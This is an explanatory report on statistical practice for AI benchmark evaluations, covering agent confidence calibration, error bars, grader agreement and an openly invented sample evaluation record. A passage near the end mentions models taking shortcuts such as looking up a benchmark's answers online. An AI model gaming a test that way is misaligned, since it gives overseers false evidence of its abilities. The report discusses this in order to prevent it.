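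*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of its January 2026 draft, describes consistent practices for testing AI as "only beginning to emerge". Researchers at Princeton University, who had tested 14 models with 12 measures of reliability, argue in a response to the draft that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient".

### Confidence during an agent's run

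An agent that works through many steps also needs a measure of confidence in the whole task, because confidence in each step does not determine it. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, and fails if any step is wrong. The agent succeeds about 35% of the time if errors are independent, 90% of the time if all ten steps go wrong in the same runs, and never if every run contains exactly one error.

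*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* therefore proposes an evaluation protocol in which the agent states, at several checkpoints during a run, the chance that its final answer will be right. The tester later pairs each stated chance with the outcome of the run and calculates the ECE over all the pairs. The paper calls the result trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE).

In one demonstration, the open model Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several articles. It could take up to six steps and succeeded on 65.7% of the questions. The TC-ECE was 0.125, but this figure hid a large change during the runs:

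| | Average stated chance minus share of successful runs |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | −16.6 percentage points |
| Step 6 | +32.0 percentage points |

The agent was underconfident at the start and very overconfident by the end, although only 15 runs reached the sixth step. When the researchers corrected the stated chances using all steps together, TC-ECE fell to 0.028, which looks nearly perfect, but the overconfidence in late steps hardly changed. Someone using the corrected figures to decide whether to stop a long run would still be misled.

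The protocol therefore requires results for each step, with the direction of the error and the number of runs, as well as a Brier score and a measure of discrimination. Testers must calculate margins of error by resampling whole runs, because all the checkpoints in a run share one outcome. They should also compare the agent with a simple formula that uses only the number of steps that have passed. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same 300 questions, its stated probabilities had a worse Brier score than the formula's.

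The formula must not use a run's total length, which is unknown until the run ends, even though three-step runs succeeded 77% of the time and six-step runs 13%. The paper presents TC-ECE as a starting point rather than an established standard, and its demonstrations cover only a few models and tasks.

### Margins of error

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score. For an accuracy or error rate *p* on *n* independent questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of *p*. With 24 errors in 100 questions, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points and the interval runs from about 16% to 32%.

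This formula is unreliable for small tests. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the standard error is zero, as if its accuracy were certain. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, on which Miller's formula rests.) One alternative they recommend is the Wilson interval, with *z* = 1.96:

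[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 24 errors in 100 answers, the interval for the error rate is (0.259 ± 0.086)/1.038, or about 17% to 33%, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as one in six or as high as one in three. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the interval for accuracy is 84% to 100%.

Comparing two models question by question can give a clearer result than comparing their totals. Suppose one model gets 24 of 100 questions wrong and a second gets 16 of the same questions wrong. If we treat the tests as unrelated, the difference of eight percentage points has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance. But if 14 of the errors are on questions both models got wrong, Miller's method for paired results gives a margin of under seven points, which is good evidence that the second model is better. This calculation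 requires the individual results, which is another reason to publish them.

Related questions make a test score less precise than the same number of independent questions would. If a test asks ten questions about one passage, a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong. For Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test of this kind, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the shared passages, compared with 0.44 without. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to using about a ninth as many independent questions. Repeating a question also adds less information than asking a new one.

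The statistical methods are old, and *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for them, argues that the field had the statistics but lacked a standard tool. NIST adds that testers should state what their margin of error refers to. Two models can differ clearly on a benchmark's fixed questions even when the evidence is too weak to show a difference on similar questions in general.

### What survey research offers as a precedent

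A margin of error covers only error due to chance. Survey researchers have long used the term "total survey error" for all the ways a survey's result can differ from the truth. Prabhudesai and colleagues trace two of their categories, prompt ambiguity and model uncertainty, to this framework. They hope a common taxonomy will help researchers and regulators track and correct uncertainty.

Many of the problems have close counterparts:

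| Survey | Test of a language model |
|---|---|
| The list of people to contact leaves out part of the population | The questions leave out much of what users ask |
| Only some people on the list take part in the sample | The test contains only some of the possible questions |
| Some people decline to answer | The model abstains |
| People understand a question in different ways | The model picks one reading of an ambiguous question |
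| A clerk records an answer incorrectly | A grader marks a correct answer wrong |

The framework encourages testers to look for each kind of error separately, since a larger sample does not fix all of them. A test with ten thousand ambiguous questions can have a narrow margin of error and still produce a misleading score. However, survey researchers have not fully solved the problem of reporting these errors. Pollsters usually publish a margin for sampling error alone because the other errors are harder to measure, and people who test language models could easily do the same.

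### Judging a signal by users' decisions

Even a complete record of a test may not show whether a confidence signal helps users. In *From Calibration to Collaboration*, Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty and 22 benchmarks used to test them. They argue that researchers are improving scores without knowing whether higher scores are related to better decisions.

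Their first objection is that the tests are unrealistic. Fifteen of the 22 benchmarks were multiple-choice, a format users rarely use. Only two had a real use, realistic questions and enough difficulty that people might want help, and both were built from Google searches. None involved decisions with serious consequences. Only one benchmark deliberately included aleatory uncertainty, so a method could do well without being tested on questions whose outcomes vary.

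The second objection concerns calibration itself. Devic and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people performed better with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated advice, possibly because people react too little to a calibrated figure and an exaggerated one moves them closer to the right decision. Devic and colleagues want experiments that compare people who get advice with an uncertainty estimate, the same advice without the estimate, or no advice.

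They also answer two objections to their view. The first is that simple tests lay the groundwork and realistic ones can come later. They reply that research on explaining AI decisions began the same way, and that researchers later found that explanations sometimes made people's decisions worse. The second objection is that studies with people are slow and expensive. They reply that a failed product costs more, citing a sepsis warning tool from the health software company Epic that performed poorly in use and lost the trust of hospital staff.

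There are strong reasons to test signals on users, but these tests cannot replace calibration scores. An exaggerated confidence of 95% may help a cautious reader but mislead a trusting one, or a program that takes the number literally. Results from one group of users also depend on how often the answers are right, as the experiments with hedges showed. A developer can record a calibrated number and separately test which way of displaying it leads to the best decisions.

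### Agreement, long answers and gaming

Shared categories are useful only if different people apply them in the same way. The percentage of answers on which two graders agree can be misleading, because they will sometimes agree by chance. If each grader independently marks a random 90% of answers correct, they will agree on about 82% of the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. If two graders each mark 90% of answers correct and agree on 90% of all answers, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

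Reuel and colleagues report agreement (kappa) of 0.87 to 0.90 between two people who classified recommendations about AI testing from published papers. This shows that trained people can apply detailed categories consistently, but classifying errors in chatbot answers is a different task. The source of uncertainty is probably even harder to classify, because one question can involve several sources and the answer may not show which one caused an error. It makes sense to require the outcome in every record, but to make the source optional and allow more than one source label.

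Shared categories still work least well for long answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest grouping answers by meaning, but only as a first step. Testers often use a language model to grade answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises checking the model's grades against human judgments on a representative sample, and mentions prediction-powered inference as a way to combine the two.

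Suppose an automatic grader marks 20% of 1,000 answers as wrong. People check a random sample of 100 of the 1,000 answers and find 26 wrong, while the grader found 20 in the same sample. The basic version of the method adds this six-point difference to the grader's overall rate, giving an estimated error rate of 26%. This corrects for a lenient grader, but it requires people who can recognize the right answer and agree on what counts as an error.

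Developers can also game a measure without falsifying anything. They can train on the test questions, try many prompts and report the best result, or publish only favorable tests. Models sometimes find shortcuts too, such as looking up a benchmark's answers online. The network's guidance recommends blocking internet access when the test doesn't need it. It also recommends adjusting prompts on one set of questions and reporting results from a separate set, typically 20–30% of the total. For a 500-question test, the final score would then be based on only 100 to 150 questions, which widens its margin of error.

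Hidden questions are another protection. In July 2026, NIST announced a program that tests models on data their developers cannot see, with common measures and scoring, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. But outsiders cannot check hidden tests for ambiguous questions or mistakes in the answer key. Registering a test plan in advance would make it harder to drop unfavorable results, but none of the 635 benchmarks in Reuel and colleagues' collection had a link to such a plan.

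### One record for different readers

Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who test AI, build with it or work on policy. Nearly all the technical testers wanted enough detail to repeat a test, while the policy specialists wanted clear conclusions and had little time to piece them together. *Evaluation Cards* therefore offers a research view and a summary view of the same data. The research view lists missing settings, while the summary view describes them in a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The interviewees' reactions were mostly positive, but the team has not yet systematically tested how well people understand the cards.

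Here is a record for an invented test of an invented model:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | 100 unrelated questions about public services, drawn at random from 5,000 |
| Model and tools | Model X, version of 12 October 2026, through the developer's API; default settings; no web search |
| Unit counted | Whole answers, one attempt per question |
| Outcome | 56 correct, 4 partly correct, 24 wrong, 16 abstained; partly correct answers count as correct below |
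| Error type | 14 false statements, 6 outdated answers, 4 accepted false premises |
| Source of uncertainty | Of the 40 wrong answers and abstentions: 31 missing knowledge, 6 unclear question, 3 both |
| Grading | Two people with an answer key; they agreed on 94 outcomes (kappa 0.90) and a third person settled the rest |
| Error rate, 95% Wilson interval | 24% of all questions (17–33%); 29% of attempted questions (20–39%) |
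| Guessing when not correct | 60% (45–74%), from only 40 questions |
| Confidence signal | Verbalized percentage, requested with the answer |
| Confidence results | Of 50 answers at 95%, 44 correct; of 34 answers at 60%, 16 correct |
| Calibration | ECE 0.094, with one bin for each stated value |
| Discrimination | AUROC 0.74 |
| Both together | Brier score 0.173; always stating average accuracy would score 0.204 |
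| Effect on users' decisions | Not tested |

A researcher could check the calculations or apply a different rule, such as counting the partly correct answers as wrong, which would raise the error rate to 28%. A regulator or buyer might need only this summary: "Without web search, the model gave wrong answers to 24 of 100 questions about public services and declined to answer 16. When it stated 95% confidence, it was right 88% of the time."

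Someone who has just asked a chatbot about a benefit payment needs a usable signal beside the answer. The record can help indirectly, because it gives the developer a reason to lower the displayed 95% to about 88%. But with only 50 such answers, the true figure could be from 76% to 94%, so the developer should test more questions before choosing a number to display.
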